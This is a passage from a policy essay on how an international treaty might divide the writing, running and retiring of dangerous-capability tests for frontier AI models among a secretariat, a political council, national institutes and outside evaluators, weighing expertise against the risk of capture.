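| Secretariat | Good if it can match companies' pay | Weeks to months | Fairly free of companies, less so of the states that fund it | Its largest funders, and companies that might hire its staff |
| Political council | Low | Slow, except in an emergency | None from governments | States with leading developers |
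| Network of national institutes | High in a few countries | Moderate, because members must agree | Each institute answers to its own government | The country with the best institute |
| Outside evaluators | High but thinly spread | Fast | Free of governments, but often dependent on developers for access | Developers that provide access or money |

A secretariat is permanent and answers to every member, which makes it seem the natural choice to write the test, but it is hard to staff. Few people can write a hard hacking task and check that it works, and the companies whose models the secretariat tests want to hire the same people. An official who expects to work for one of those companies in two years has some reason not to upset it.

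The political council, by contrast, has the authority to decide how much danger states will accept, but it can't tell whether a task is broken. If it also chose the tasks, members would presumably bargain over them as they do over tariffs, with one state accepting more browser-attack tasks in return for fewer attempts.

National institutes have much of the relevant public experience. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI have built and run cyber tests of the kind the hypothetical treaty needs. But China isn't in the institutes' network and would have little reason to accept a test that the network's ten members had written. The institutes' powers aren't secure either, as Anthropic showed when it released a model without sending it to the British institute.

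Outside evaluators can revise a test fastest, as METR has done, but much depends on who they are and who pays them. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a programme that could lead to compulsory technical audits before highly capable models go into use in the EU. Capgemini is a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, so it knows the technology but also has a commercial interest in wider adoption. Its audits could still be reliable, but the parties to a treaty would want to know who its other clients are.

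The leading developers may also want to write the test themselves. According to Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026), the three companies are considering a self-regulatory body modelled on those in finance, which might need a new law to avoid breaching competition rules. Such a body would have excellent expertise but an obvious risk of capture, since the companies would be writing a test that their competitors would have to pass before selling anything.

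The French developer Mistral has already made a similar complaint. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it objects to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". It says the approach of a recent safety report penalises developers that, like Mistral, publish their models' weights. Mistral is also defending its own business, but a testing condition can easily favour one business model. Testing with safeguards on would make a model with published weights look safer than it is, because users can remove the safeguards. Testing with safeguards off would ignore a protection that an online service's customers can't remove.

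None of the four bodies does well on everything, which suggests dividing the work among them. The Oxford survey suggests the same, because its experts rejected letting companies set thresholds alone and leaned against letting governments do so.

### Separating those who write, run and retire tests

The jobs need different qualities. Writing tasks takes expertise, running them takes trust from both sides, and setting the line takes political authority. Whoever retires a test needs to have no stake in the result. One arrangement would be:

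- National institutes, including China's, write a large pool of tasks.
- The secretariat runs the test but can't change the tasks or the line.
- The political council sets the line and the duty, without seeing the scores of unreleased models.
- A panel of outside evaluators retires a test when it meets conditions that the treaty states in advance, and has no part in writing the next one.

Anyone who wanted to target one company's model would then need help from at least one other body. The test writers could skew the pool but couldn't set the threshold, and the council that can change the threshold wouldn't know whether the next model would score above or below it.

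Separating the measurement from the limit may also make it easier to start. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies agree on measuring but not on the limit. Governments in the same position could build the test and run it for a year while they argued about the limit. The drawback is that they would already know how everyone's models scored when they chose it.

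Running the test is the hardest job to hand to one body, because whoever runs it sees both the secret tasks and the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states would inspect together and that could run computations without revealing their contents. They also recommend opening the testing equipment to inspection while keeping the test's content secret. They think states can't yet verify rules for AI in data centres, but could within a few years with a serious effort. Until then, members would have to trust the secretariat's staff or send observers.

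A lottery could limit the writers' influence further. If the pool held 300 tasks and the secretariat drew 100 at random after a developer submitted its model, no writer could aim for an exact score. For a model that could solve half the pool, the draw alone would give its score a standard deviation of about 4 points. This would make both favouritism and honest results less precise, and it would not correct a pool that leaned towards one kind of attack from the start.

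Dividing the work among several bodies also has drawbacks. If four bodies each have a 90 per cent chance of finishing their part of a revision on time, and the delays are independent, all four finish on time only about 66 per cent of the time. A late revision leaves the old test in force, which may be to someone's advantage. The field is also small enough that the same people could write tasks for a national institute one year and sit on the retirement panel the next, so the treaty would need a rule about how soon they could move.
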